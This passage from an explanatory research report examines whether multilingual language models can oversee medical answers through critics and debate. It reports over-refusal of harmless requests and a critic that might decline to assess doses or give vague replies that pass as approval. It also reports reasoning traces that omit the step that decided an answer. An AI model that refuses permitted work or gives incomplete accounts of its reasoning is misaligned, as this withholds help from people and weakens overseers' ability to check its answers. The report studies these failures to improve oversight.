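- with probability 1 − π, the scores are α_t·z_b, where z_b has a different favourite (biased error)

Suppose that in Hindi the model gives the right answer with a probability of 80% and each of two wrong answers with a probability of 10%. If α_t is half of α_s, the probabilities in Hebrew become about 59%, 21% and 21%. The right answer is still the most likely, but a single Hebrew answer has about a 41% chance of being wrong.

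Piratla and colleagues also prove that when the error is unbiased, high confidence in the source language guarantees fairly high confidence in the target language. If p is the probability of the favourite answer in the source language, m is the number of possible answers and γ is α_t/α_s, then its probability in the target language is at least

1 / (1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − p)/p)^γ)

With three answers and γ = 0.5, this gives 59% when p is 80%, as in the example, and 88% when p is 99%. In their experiments, answers in the two languages did agree more often when the model was more confident in the source language.

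#### Repeated sampling

Repeated sampling affects the two kinds of error differently. Combining more samples brings the answers in the two languages closer together when the model's most common answer is the same in both, but makes the disagreement clearer when it differs.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, would be a simpler way to reduce the scatter, but it would also make repeated answers weak evidence of accuracy. At zero temperature, Gemini gave the founding year as 1986 every time. Similarly, a nurse who got the same dose five times in a row at that setting would learn very little about whether it was right.

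Piratla and colleagues drew ten answers per question from each of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They turned the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and measured the distance between the average answer in the source language and the average answer in the target language. The distance shrank steadily as they added samples. On about 90% of ECLeKTic questions, it became as small as the distance between answers that were all correct. On a multiple-choice test that mixed languages within a question, the figure was about 95%. From these results, they estimate that 90–95% of examples show unbiased error.

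I would treat this estimate as an upper limit. It covers all questions, including those on which the two languages agreed from the start, so it is not the share of errors that are unbiased. The ECLeKTic calculation also averages over all 11 target languages, which could hide a systematic error in one of them. Questions that ask for a year give cleaner evidence. On those questions, with ten samples, the difference in accuracy between source and target languages was no longer statistically significant for three of four models.

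#### Gains and limits

The paper's best-known figure, a gain of up to 12 points, comes from a different method. Piratla and colleagues put the question and five translations of it into a single prompt, and the model gave one answer. The share of questions answered correctly in both the source and target languages rose from 23.7% to 35.7% for DeepSeek-R1, and by 3.5 to 5.1 points for the other four models. The translations came from the test itself and people had already checked them, whereas the nurse would have to rely on machine translations.

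The results also provide little evidence about languages like Hausa. ECLeKTic covers English, French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian, and the multiple-choice test covers five European languages. In a separate breakdown, Hebrew and Indonesian represented low-resource languages. Adding five translations helped all six models that Piratla and colleagues tested when the fact came from English or Chinese and the question was in Hebrew or Indonesian. But when both the fact and the question were in the low-resource group, the translations lowered the scores of four of the six models. GPT-5's score fell from 46.6% to 31.0%, though this group has only about 60 questions.

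Piratla and colleagues say that their analysis may hold only for languages that are well represented in the training data. They also don't know why answers vary more in the target language.

### What voting can fix

Suppose the nurse asks a model the same question nine times and takes the most common answer. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, and all wrong answers are the same, the chance that at least five are right is

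Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k) ≈ 73%

If each answer has only a 40% chance of being correct and all the wrong answers give the same dose, the same vote lowers the chance of a correct result to 27%. If the wrong answers are instead spread evenly over six doses, the correct dose can win with far fewer than five votes.

| Chance that one answer is right | Wrong answers | Chance that the right answer wins the vote |
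|---|---|---|
| 60% | all the same | 73% |
| 40% | all the same | 27% |
| 40% | spread over six doses | 67% |

Voting therefore removes scattered errors but reinforces systematic ones, and the nurse can't tell which has happened from the winning answer alone. A split vote is a useful warning, but all the votes may agree simply because the model is consistently wrong.

Real majority votes in one language can do worse than this calculation suggests. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested general facts in 13 languages, including Bengali. When a model reasoned about each question in the question's own language, a single attempt was right 62.1% of the time and a majority vote over 13 attempts was right 61.2% of the time. When each of the 13 attempts went through a different language, the vote was right 72.3% of the time. For Bengali,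 voting across languages raised accuracy to 65.0%, from 44.4% for a direct answer.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all the errors are random variation, because 13 votes in one language should then have helped. The questions and models differ from those of Piratla and colleagues, and voting would also fail if the answers varied around a wrong source answer. Still, the result suggests that comparing answers across several languages is a better check than making several attempts in one.

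### Names and scripts

Another explanation is that the model fails to connect names across languages. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to translate the names in 2,619 facts between 17 languages. Models recalled facts more consistently in the language pairs where they translated names well. When a model could translate neither name in a fact, it got the fact right in both languages less than 10% of the time.

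Llama 3.1 8B could translate at least one name in 99% of cases, but it recalled only 60% of the facts correctly in both languages. That leaves many errors that a failure to recognise names doesn't obviously explain.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues also tried adding the English name in brackets after the original one. This raised accuracy in every model, from 43% to 56% in OLMo 2 13B, which was trained mostly on English, but only from 73% to 76% in the more multilingual Gemma 3 12B. Piratla and colleagues similarly found that using the source-language names in a translated question closed 60–70% of the gap in Gemini 2.0 models.

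The two explanations are compatible, since a model that is unsure which organisation "Kreeda Bharti" refers to in Hebrew may well give scattered dates for it. But Piratla and colleagues offer a counterexample. Models answer a question about the Indian hill of Pavagadh correctly in almost every language, though the name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

Part of the difficulty seems to come from the writing system. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) reports that five models were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the source and target languages shared a script, after allowing for how well each model read the target language. Sharing a language family made no measurable difference. When the scripts differed, supplying names in their original script helped by only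 2.1 points, so names explain at most part of the barrier.

Modern Hausa mostly uses the Latin alphabet, as English does, which should make the nurse's case easier than a question in Hindi or Hebrew. But a model's ability to read the target language also mattered a great deal, and small models are likely to struggle to read Hausa. The nurse could add the English drug names in brackets with almost no effort.

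### When sources in two languages disagree

Giving a model documents avoids much of the recall problem but creates another problem if the documents conflict. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They asked the same question in both languages. The facts were too recent for the models to have learned them in training.

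Ki and colleagues gave eight models two articles, one in English and one in another language. When only one article contained the answer, the larger commercial models generally found it whichever language the question was in. Three small open models did so less reliably, with gaps of 12 to 18 points between languages. When the researchers changed the English article to contradict the other one, all eight models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. They gave the answer from the non-English article 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that language than when it was in English. Reversing which article held the true fact made little difference.

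In the clinic, a model could follow an outdated Hausa leaflet over a current English chart just because the nurse wrote in Hausa. Two debaters would probably share this preference, and the nurse might never hear about the chart. Ki and colleagues removed the preference almost completely through training, cutting the gap in Llama 3.1 8B from 63.0 to 1.5 points. But the training needs examples where someone has already decided which document is right.

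### Training and steering for consistency

von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared four ways of training models to recall facts more consistently. They built a set of about 59,000 facts in 12 languages, including Swahili and Bengali, and trained two models with 7 billion parameters. One, OLMo 2, had learned mainly from English and the other, Qwen 2.5, from many languages. No method was best at everything:

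| Method | What the model learns from | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | correct answers in each language | accuracy on multiple-choice questions like those in training |
| DCO | matching its answer distributions across languages | consistency on those questions |
| CM-Align | its own behaviour in English | written answers from OLMo |
| A form of GRPO | rewards for correct answers, with a bonus if all 12 languages are right | written answers from Qwen, including in new languages |

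The gains varied widely between settings. For example, DCO hardly changed Qwen's written answers, while GRPO raised their accuracy by 9.4 points in languages from the training set and 8.2 points in others. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach to reasoning problems, training a model to match its answer in each language to the pooled answer from all languages.

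Prompting can also change a model's answers without retraining. Manev tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Telling the model to answer from the perspective of someone from the relevant country worked best overall, ahead of both activation steering, which alters the model's internal state as it writes, and a small trained add-on. That suggests the model often has several answers available and that the prompt helps determine which one it gives. But matching another language's answers, which was Manev's aim, doesn't make the English answers more accurate.

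### What this means for debate

Two copies of one model may share false beliefs as well as gaps in knowledge. If both believe the wrong dose is correct, a critic that is free to agree would approve it. In a debate with assigned sides, one copy would have to argue for the right dose, but it might argue badly because it would normally reject that answer.

The critic's average accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because a critic that is right 70% of the time could be wrong on exactly the questions where the nurse needs it.

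Asking the same question in two languages can catch some of these errors. For example, model A from the first table is wrong on 45 of the 100 questions in Hausa. Its English and Hausa answers differ on 38 questions, and the Hausa answer is wrong on 33 of those. By questioning every answer that differs, the nurse would catch 33 of the 45 errors but also question five correct answers. When the two answers agree, they are right 81% of the time, compared with 55% for all the Hausa answers.

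The same check is almost useless with model B. It would catch only 10 of the 80 wrong Hausa answers, and only 22% of the answers on which the languages agree would be right. Before trusting agreement between languages, someone has to test the model on questions with known answers.

A contradiction also doesn't show which answer is right. For model A, the English answer is a reasonable first guess, but always trusting it would be a mistake. In experiments by Diskind and colleagues, going through English gave 66.2% accuracy, compared with about 70% when the model chose the language.

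Debate could be useful here because the two answers give the debaters a real disagreement to argue about. The nurse can ask each debater which weight band it used and where the number comes from. Diskind and colleagues found the right answer in at least one of the 13 languages for 86.3% of questions, but the vote picked it for only 72.3%. Some of those right answers will have been lucky guesses, but a judge who could recognise more of them would do better than the vote. The debaters should also quote any conflicting documents in both languages, so that the language of the debate doesn't determine which document the nurse sees.

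Training for consistency could weaken this check. When von Rad and colleagues trained OLMo with DCO, the share of facts it got right in all 12 languages rose by 4.7 percentage points, but the share it got consistently wrong also rose, by 2.6 points. They warn that such training can spread false facts across languages. If a false fact spread from one language to the other, a nurse comparing the Hausa and English answers would find no contradiction to investigate.

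## Refusals and safety tuning across languages

Even a model that knows the right dose may decline to give it because of its safety tuning. Researchers often measure the effect of this training with a refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. That number hides four different outcomes:

- a proper refusal, when the model declines a harmful request
- a harmful answer, when it helps with one
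- an over-refusal, when it declines a harmless request
- an unintelligible or off-topic reply to either kind of request

Suppose two invented models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in Hausa:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: refusal | 60 | 60 |
| Harmful requests: harmful answer | 35 | 5 |
| Harmful requests: unintelligible or off-topic | 5 | 35 |
| Harmless requests: useful answer | 90 | 25 |
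| Harmless requests: refusal | 5 | 40 |
| Harmless requests: unintelligible or off-topic | 5 | 35 |

Both models refuse 60% of harmful requests. Model X is more dangerous, but the nurse could use it. Model Y gives few harmful answers partly because its Hausa is poor, as with Lemofouet and colleagues' model before its safety tuning.

### Harmful and harmless requests

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately in 23 languages. On average, models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They still answered harmless requests in low-resource languages, so a general failure to follow instructions doesn't explain the drop.

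The models' internal states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers computed a harmfulness score from those states, and in most languages a harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. Yet some models refused few harmful requests even in languages where this score separated the two kinds of request well.

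Models can also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. *TukaBench* (2026) includes harmless prompts in English and six African languages, and models refused a large share of them, often close to half. The researchers suspect that the models react to alarming words rather than the meaning of the whole sentence. The languages differed more clearly in off-topic or incoherent replies, which were more common in the African languages. A nurse who asks how much isoniazid is toxic could therefore be refused in either English or Hausa, but is more likely to get an off-topic reply in Hausa.

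### Separating the model, the request and the language

If a model gives unsafe replies to 20% of harmful requests in Swahili, the model may be weak, the requests may be hard, or the translations may be bad. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. Here the models are the students, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer.

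The study used 315 prompts, nearly all written to be harmful, in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models from five developers. They ran most of the models at four temperatures, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each language, for a total of 1.9 million replies.

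GPT-5.2 graded each reply from 1 (full help with the harmful request) to 5 (a clear refusal), and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe. Two people checked 300 replies and agreed with the safe-or-unsafe verdict on 93.2% and 96.6% of them.

The chance that model j replies safely to prompt i in language L is

P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at zero, more for positive numbers and less for negative ones. The other terms are:

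- θ_j, the model's general robustness, and δ_jL, how much safer or less safe it is in this language
- β_i, how hard the prompt is for models to handle safely in English
- γ_L, how much harder the language makes all prompts
- τ_iL, the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language
- α_i, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. The next table uses invented numbers, with α set to 1.

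| Case | Model: θ + δ | Request: β + γ + τ | Chance of a safe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 + 0 | 0.5 + 0 + 0 | 82% |
| Swahili, ordinary prompt | 2.0 − 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 | 73% |
| Swahili, prompt with its own gap | 2.0 − 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.3 + 1.5 | 38% |
| Swahili, a model that is safer outside English | 2.0 + 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 | 88% |

A plain failure rate would mix all three Swahili cases together, and the formula alone can't fully separate them. If every prompt were harder in Swahili by the same amount, either a large γ or 315 equal values of τ could explain it. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved most alike across languages and assumed that their τ was close to zero. They also assumed that most other prompts had a small τ unless the data clearly showed otherwise.

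In simulations based on the study's estimates, between 2.5% and 27% of the chosen anchors had a gap after all, depending on how common such gaps were. The completed model still predicted the safety of replies well. When Zhang and colleagues left out a whole language and predicted its results, a randomly chosen safe reply was predicted to be safer than a randomly chosen unsafe one 87.5% of the time.

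### Models that were less safe in English

Earlier work had led Zhang and colleagues to expect more failures in low-resource languages. GPT models often fitted that pattern, doing worst in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Anthropic's Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of replies were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the Grok models that answered without first writing out their reasoning, the figures were 35.4% and 18.8%.

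The count of 22 makes the pattern look broader than it is, because many configurations are the same model at different settings. Counting each model once gives 6 of 16. DeepSeek's reversal matters little in practice because its overall failure rate was only about 3%.

Incomprehension doesn't fully explain why Grok looked safer in Bengali than in English. Zhang and colleagues found signs of it in only 2.2% of Grok's replies in the low-resource languages. After they corrected for it, the English failure rate was still at least six points higher than in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese.

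The reversal also appeared on a second set of prompts, in 22 of 53 configurations. These included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than on the first set, so which models show the reversal depends partly on the test. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for it. The result rules out the assumption that safety is always weaker in languages with fewer resources.

The two studies used different models and prompts, which may explain why Zhang and colleagues' result seems to contradict the drop from 87.9% to 43.9%. That drop comes from models whose internal states researchers could inspect, including the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested only closed commercial models. An offline clinic would need an open model.

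### Unpredictable replies and bad translations

Zhang and colleagues had each configuration answer every prompt ten times, so they could also check whether its responses were consistent. Models more often refused a prompt on some attempts and complied on others in low-resource languages, and did so least often in English. A safety test that asks each question once can therefore be especially misleading in Swahili or Javanese. The more robust models also tended to be less predictable, while Grok's failures were more consistent.

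Prompts that were harder than a language's general effect would predict (a prompt-specific gap, τ) were most common in the lowest-resource languages. Excluding the anchors, they made up 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps occurred more often for physical harms such as theft and weapons than for abstract ones such as discrimination.

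Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. In the Bengali version, a question about how to hot-wire a car became one about how to warm a car. Only 43% of replies to it counted as safe, though some of the others may have been harmless because the mistranslated question was harmless.

Native speakers rated 945 of the translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 11% of them. Among the prompts with the 50 largest gaps, six were severely mistranslated, compared with two expected by chance. Native speakers also examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to US social security numbers.

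The 1% figure is less certain for Swahili and Javanese, because no native speakers rated those translations. Zhang and colleagues relied instead on automated quality scores, and in Bengali such scores matched native speakers' ratings only weakly.

The study provides little evidence about over-refusal because it had no separate set of harmless requests. However, GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or open to a harmless reading, including one about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A model that refused to answer such a prompt could still have scored as safe.

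The grading policy is also a poor fit for a clinic. It lists "unqualified medical, legal, or financial advice for high-stakes decisions" among the content that models should refuse. A model tuned to a strict reading of that policy might decline to tell the nurse how many tablets to give.

### Official tests

Governments have run multilingual tests through a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their main purpose was to develop a shared way of testing, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

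*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Singapore-led round of testing in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. Testers gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. They counted a reply as acceptable if it was both safe and relevant, and recorded refusals separately.

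Human raters judged 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's acceptable, on average across languages. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but all were within about 10–15% of it. On privacy, however, the acceptability of English replies was about 8% lower than that of the best other language for one model and 14% lower for the other.

Some individual replies had problems that don't show up in these averages. When a Swahili prompt asked what to do after someone hacks a tax account, a model explained how to view the account's transactions. In French, some replies counted as acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the instruction. One model refused harmless questions about intellectual property more often in Farsi than in English, though only one person rated the Farsi replies.

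Human and automated ratings differed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%; in Swahili it was at most 5%. The true rates may be higher, because the human raters could see the automated verdicts before giving their own.

Automated raters can also get the refusal rate badly wrong. In one set of 400 Japanese replies, people counted 152 refusals and the automated rater found only 67 of them, which would make the model's refusal rate 17% instead of 38%. In Farsi, the automated rater usually missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the reply. Models often gave reasons before declining in Farsi, perhaps because a blunt refusal can seem impolite.

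In the next round, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, in nine languages. An agent passed if it refused a malicious task or completed a harmless one safely, so refusing a harmless task counted as a failure. The agents passed 46% and 23% of tasks on average. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but the languages did not rank consistently.

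These pass rates also don't separate unsafe behaviour from incompetence. In English, agents failed about 30% of harmless tasks because they couldn't carry them out. Human raters disagreed with one automated rater on 15–36% of tasks and with the other on 23–41%, more than in the earlier round. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. With only 156 tasks per language, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

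Neither round included Hausa, although Azime and colleagues rate it "fully ready" for safety tests.

### What developers have promised

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading developers voluntarily pledged to strengthen their testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped that binding agreements would follow. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that the official outcome omitted many of the risks discussed at the summit.

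Developers are expected to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. They have a lot of choice in what to publish. A developer could plausibly satisfy the pledge with scores on a translated knowledge test, like those Anthropic lists for Swahili and Yoruba. The nurse can't learn from such scores whether the model will discuss an overdose in Hausa. For that, a developer would have to publish all four outcomes for each language.

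Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the pledge but call current multilingual tests "imperfect at best". Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test, and few tests match the setting where people will use the model. In their example, which is close to the nurse's case, a health test translated from English may leave out the questions people in India ask about tuberculosis, which is much more common there than in most Western countries. Bhatia and colleagues want developers to publish detailed results regularly and outside groups to run their own tests.

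### When a critic or debater declines

These evaluations all scored either agents' actions or replies to users, not critiques or debates. Conclusions about how refusals affect oversight are therefore inferences, though some follow closely from the evidence.

A critic may refuse to discuss the errors that matter most. To explain why a dose is too high, it has to describe what an overdose does, and that can resemble answering a question about poisoning. The refusals in *TukaBench* make this plausible. But a critic is usually told that it is checking someone else's answer, which might prevent the refusal.

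A vague reply may be worse than an open refusal because the nurse is less likely to notice it. The closest evidence comes from the Farsi tests by Vij and colleagues. When a model was asked about creating malware, its English reply explained why this was unethical, but its Farsi reply only gave general information about software development. On a prompt about denying girls an education, the English reply strongly condemned the idea, while the Farsi reply disagreed only subtly, saying that girls could benefit from education. A critic that wrote about a wrong dose in the same way might produce a fluent paragraph on the importance of finishing treatment without clearly objecting to the dose.

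The nurse could then mistake the critic's refusal to comment for agreement. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions about doses and gets 20 wrong, and the nurse rejects an answer only if the critic objects. In English, the critic objects to 15 of the 20 wrong answers and to none of the correct ones. In Hausa, it would recognise the same 15 errors, but it declines to comment on six of them and on eight correct answers.

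| Case | Wrong doses caught | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 15 of 20 | 95% |
| Hausa, nurse takes silence as approval | 9 of 20 | 89% |
| Hausa, nurse asks a pharmacist about the 14 unreviewed answers | 15 of 20 | 95% |

When the nurse takes the critic's silence as approval, accuracy falls by only six points, but the share of errors caught falls from 75% to 45%. Asking the pharmacist instead fixes this but takes 14 extra checks. The nurse can do this only if it's clear when the critic hasn't reviewed an answer, so the critic should have to end with "right", "wrong" or "not assessed".

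Asking the critic again might also help. Zhang and colleagues found that models working in low-resource languages often refuse on one attempt and answer on the next, and a critic might do the same. Asking again wouldn't help with a critic that always refuses.

Refusals also cause problems in debate, where experimenters usually assign the sides. A model told to defend a dangerous dose may refuse, which leaves the nurse with only one argument. The refusal may also reveal the answer, since a model is more likely to decline the side that sounds harmful. Judges would then score well without learning anything from the arguments. If the correct treatment sounds dangerous, as a drug with severe side effects might, the refusal would point the nurse to the wrong answer.

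Different refusal rates could distort a comparison between languages. If debaters refused to argue the harmful side more often in English than in Hausa, debate would seem to work better in English even if the arguments were equally good. With a model like Grok, which was less safe in English, the bias could be reversed.

Excluding debates in which a model refused would not solve this. Refusals probably cluster around dangerous questions, so the remaining debates would mostly cover safer ones, and the measured oversight gain might not hold where the nurse needs it most. Zhang and colleagues treated irrelevant and incoherent replies as missing data, which did little harm because only 0.7% of replies were invalid or missing. A small model debating in Hausa could produce far more. An experiment should therefore keep debates with refusals or off-topic replies in its results, record the judge's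 verdict on each, and report how often each side refused or went off topic in each language.

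## Reasoning in one language and explaining in another

Most reasoning models write their traces mainly in English, even when they answer the nurse in fluent Hausa. Suppose that in its trace, the model puts the patient in the wrong weight band and reads a dose of three tablets from that row of the chart. In its Hausa reply, it calls three tablets the usual dose for this stage of treatment and reminds the patient not to miss a day. The reply sounds sensible but leaves out the weight band, so the nurse never sees the step that went wrong.

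Readers can't tell from an answer alone which language the model reasoned in. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training models to reason in Greek, points out that no Greek benchmark could distinguish a model that reasons in Greek from one that plans in English and translates at the end. Some models also switch languages partway through a reasoning trace, according to *AdaMame* (2026), which tests a method for training models to reason in many languages.

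### Forcing the trace into the user's language

*When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six open reasoning models could reason in a language the user chose. It used 370 questions in each of 11 languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. The questions came from AIME, an American mathematics competition; GPQA, a set of very hard science questions; and MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems.

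Asking a model to think in a particular language often failed on the harder questions. When Qi and colleagues told a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to think in French about AIME problems, it nearly always used English, and when they asked for Japanese, it mostly used Chinese. They then wrote the first sentence of the trace themselves, "By request, I will start thinking in [language]", in the chosen language, and the model usually continued in that language.

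On AIME, this raised the share of the DeepSeek model's traces in the requested language from 46% to 98%, but accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%. Accuracy also fell on GPQA, from 40.3% to 33.4%, but rose slightly on the much easier MGSM problems, from 70.2% to 71.7%. Skywork-OR1, another model of the same size, lost 15.2 points on AIME, 13.8 on GPQA and 3.5 on MGSM.

These are averages over all 11 languages. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used the same method on a multiple-choice knowledge test and reported each language separately. Each pair of figures below gives the share of the trace in the question's language, then the accuracy.

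| Model | Language | Asked to use the language | Forced to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-70B | Swahili | 6% / 63% | 90% / 62% |
| R1-Llama-70B | Yoruba | 9% / 40% | 94% / 36% |
| R1-Llama-70B | Bengali | 1% / 51% | 91% / 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | Swahili | 2% / 48% | 96% / 24% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yoruba | 7% / 42% | 91% / 20% |

The larger model lost almost no accuracy in Swahili and did better in Bengali. The smaller model lost about half of its correct answers in both African languages and scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

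Training can also change the language of the trace. Qi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 translated examples per language. Afterwards, nearly all of its Thai and Telugu traces and about 80% of its Japanese traces were in the right language, but accuracy fell again. Increasing the number of examples to 250 recovered little of the lost accuracy.

Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, dispute that a readable trace has to cost accuracy. They argue that the loss comes from adapting a model after it has already learned to reason in English. Their own model, which has only 3.35 billion parameters, learned from three kinds of data at once:

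- a large number of English traces
- machine-translated traces in 44 other languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, usually no more than 5,000 for each
- ordinary multilingual instructions and replies without traces

The model reasoned in the user's language more than 93% of the time across 60 languages, some of which had no traces in the training data. Mofakhami and colleagues report that this reduced performance only slightly. That is promising for a clinic, because a model this small could run on a laptop. But a small model that loses little by reasoning in Hausa may still be much less accurate than a large one that reasons in English. The model also learned its Hausa reasoning from translations, and Mofakhami and colleagues warn that small translation mistakes can break the logic of a trace.

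### Giving a model a trace from another language

Forcing a model to write its trace in a particular language could lower accuracy because the reasoning in the trace is worse, or because the model has trouble using reasoning in that language. Zhao and colleagues separated these causes by swapping traces. They gave a model an MGSM problem in one language and a trace it had written for the same problem in another, then asked for the answer directly.

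The model got 87% of the Telugu problems right when given Chinese traces, but only 40% of the Chinese problems right when given Telugu traces. Much of the loss therefore comes from poor traces. But when Zhao and colleagues translated Swahili or Telugu traces into English and reused them, accuracy usually went up, even though the steps were the same. The model also had trouble using its own reasoning in those languages, and debaters might have similar trouble reading each other's arguments in Hausa.

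### Does the answer depend on the trace?

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. If a model recommends the same drug dose after someone changes the patient's weight band in its trace, it probably wasn't using that part of the trace.

Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of each trace on MGSM problems. One 32-billion-parameter model repeated the wrong number in 12% of its English answers and 60% of its Swahili ones. The figures for R1-Llama-70B were 24% and 53%. But R1-Llama-8B repeated the wrong number more often in English (52%) than in Swahili (33%), and two Qwen3 models repeated it in at most 10% of answers in either language.

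In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) suggest why a model's answer often depends more on its reasoning trace in languages with less text. A model that can recall a fact in English can ignore a mistake in its trace, but if it can't recall the fact in Yoruba, it has to rely on the trace. The effect should therefore appear on factual questions but not on mathematics, where the model needs to work through the steps in every language.

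They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,347 questions in eight languages. Another model replaced one word of each trace with its opposite, and Resck and colleagues measured how much less likely the original answer became:

reliance = log P(answer | original trace) − log P(answer | altered trace)

If the probability of the answer falls from 90% to 30%, the reliance is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probability doesn't change, the reliance is zero.

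On questions about medicine, religion and general facts, the one-word mistake made the original answer noticeably less likely in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. Among factual questions with valid answers in both languages, it changed the final answer in Yoruba alone 80 times and in English alone 9 times. On mathematics and logic questions, those counts were 73 and 40, and average reliance showed no clear trend across the eight languages.

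The evidence from Yoruba is limited, though. The models produced a usable trace and answer for 97% of English questions but only 35% of Yoruba ones, and the missing answers might have shown a different pattern. In three of four stricter versions of the analysis, the difference between factual and mathematical questions was no longer statistically significant.

If the same thing happens in Hausa, the nurse could learn more from a trace about where a dose came from than a nurse in London could from an English trace. But the model would rely on the trace because it doesn't know the facts, so the trace may also contain more mistakes. A trace can also leave out something that affected the answer. Resck and colleagues cite a study in which models almost never mentioned a misleading hint that experimenters had put in the question.

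English traces matter more on hard problems. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes an experiment that cut traces short. Without any trace, models answered about 20% of MGSM problems correctly in many high-resource languages, but in Swahili they relied much more on a complete trace. On competition problems, they showed little sign of reaching answers early in any language.

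#### When the question can't be answered

If the nurse leaves out the patient's weight, the model should say that the question can't be answered. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) studied failures to say so in English, French and Greek, using 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 versions that lacked essential information or contained a contradiction. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether a problem was solvable, then checked whether the prediction matched what the model wrote.

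For Qwen3-4B, the two matched in 69.1% of cases in English and 72.8% in Greek. For Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on very little Greek, they matched in 54.4% of cases in English and 49.8% in Greek. So the models weren't consistently more faithful in either language. The classifier may also pick up information that the model doesn't use, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the model concealed anything.

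Telling the model that it could call a problem unsolvable helped a lot. Gemma 4 31B's agreement on the unsolvable problems in Greek rose from 28.7% to 78.7%. The nurse could easily add this instruction to a question. But with it, the multilingual models also rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English.

A model can answer a two-step question correctly despite failing one of the steps. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that this happened more often when the documents were in several languages.

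### The errors in MGSM

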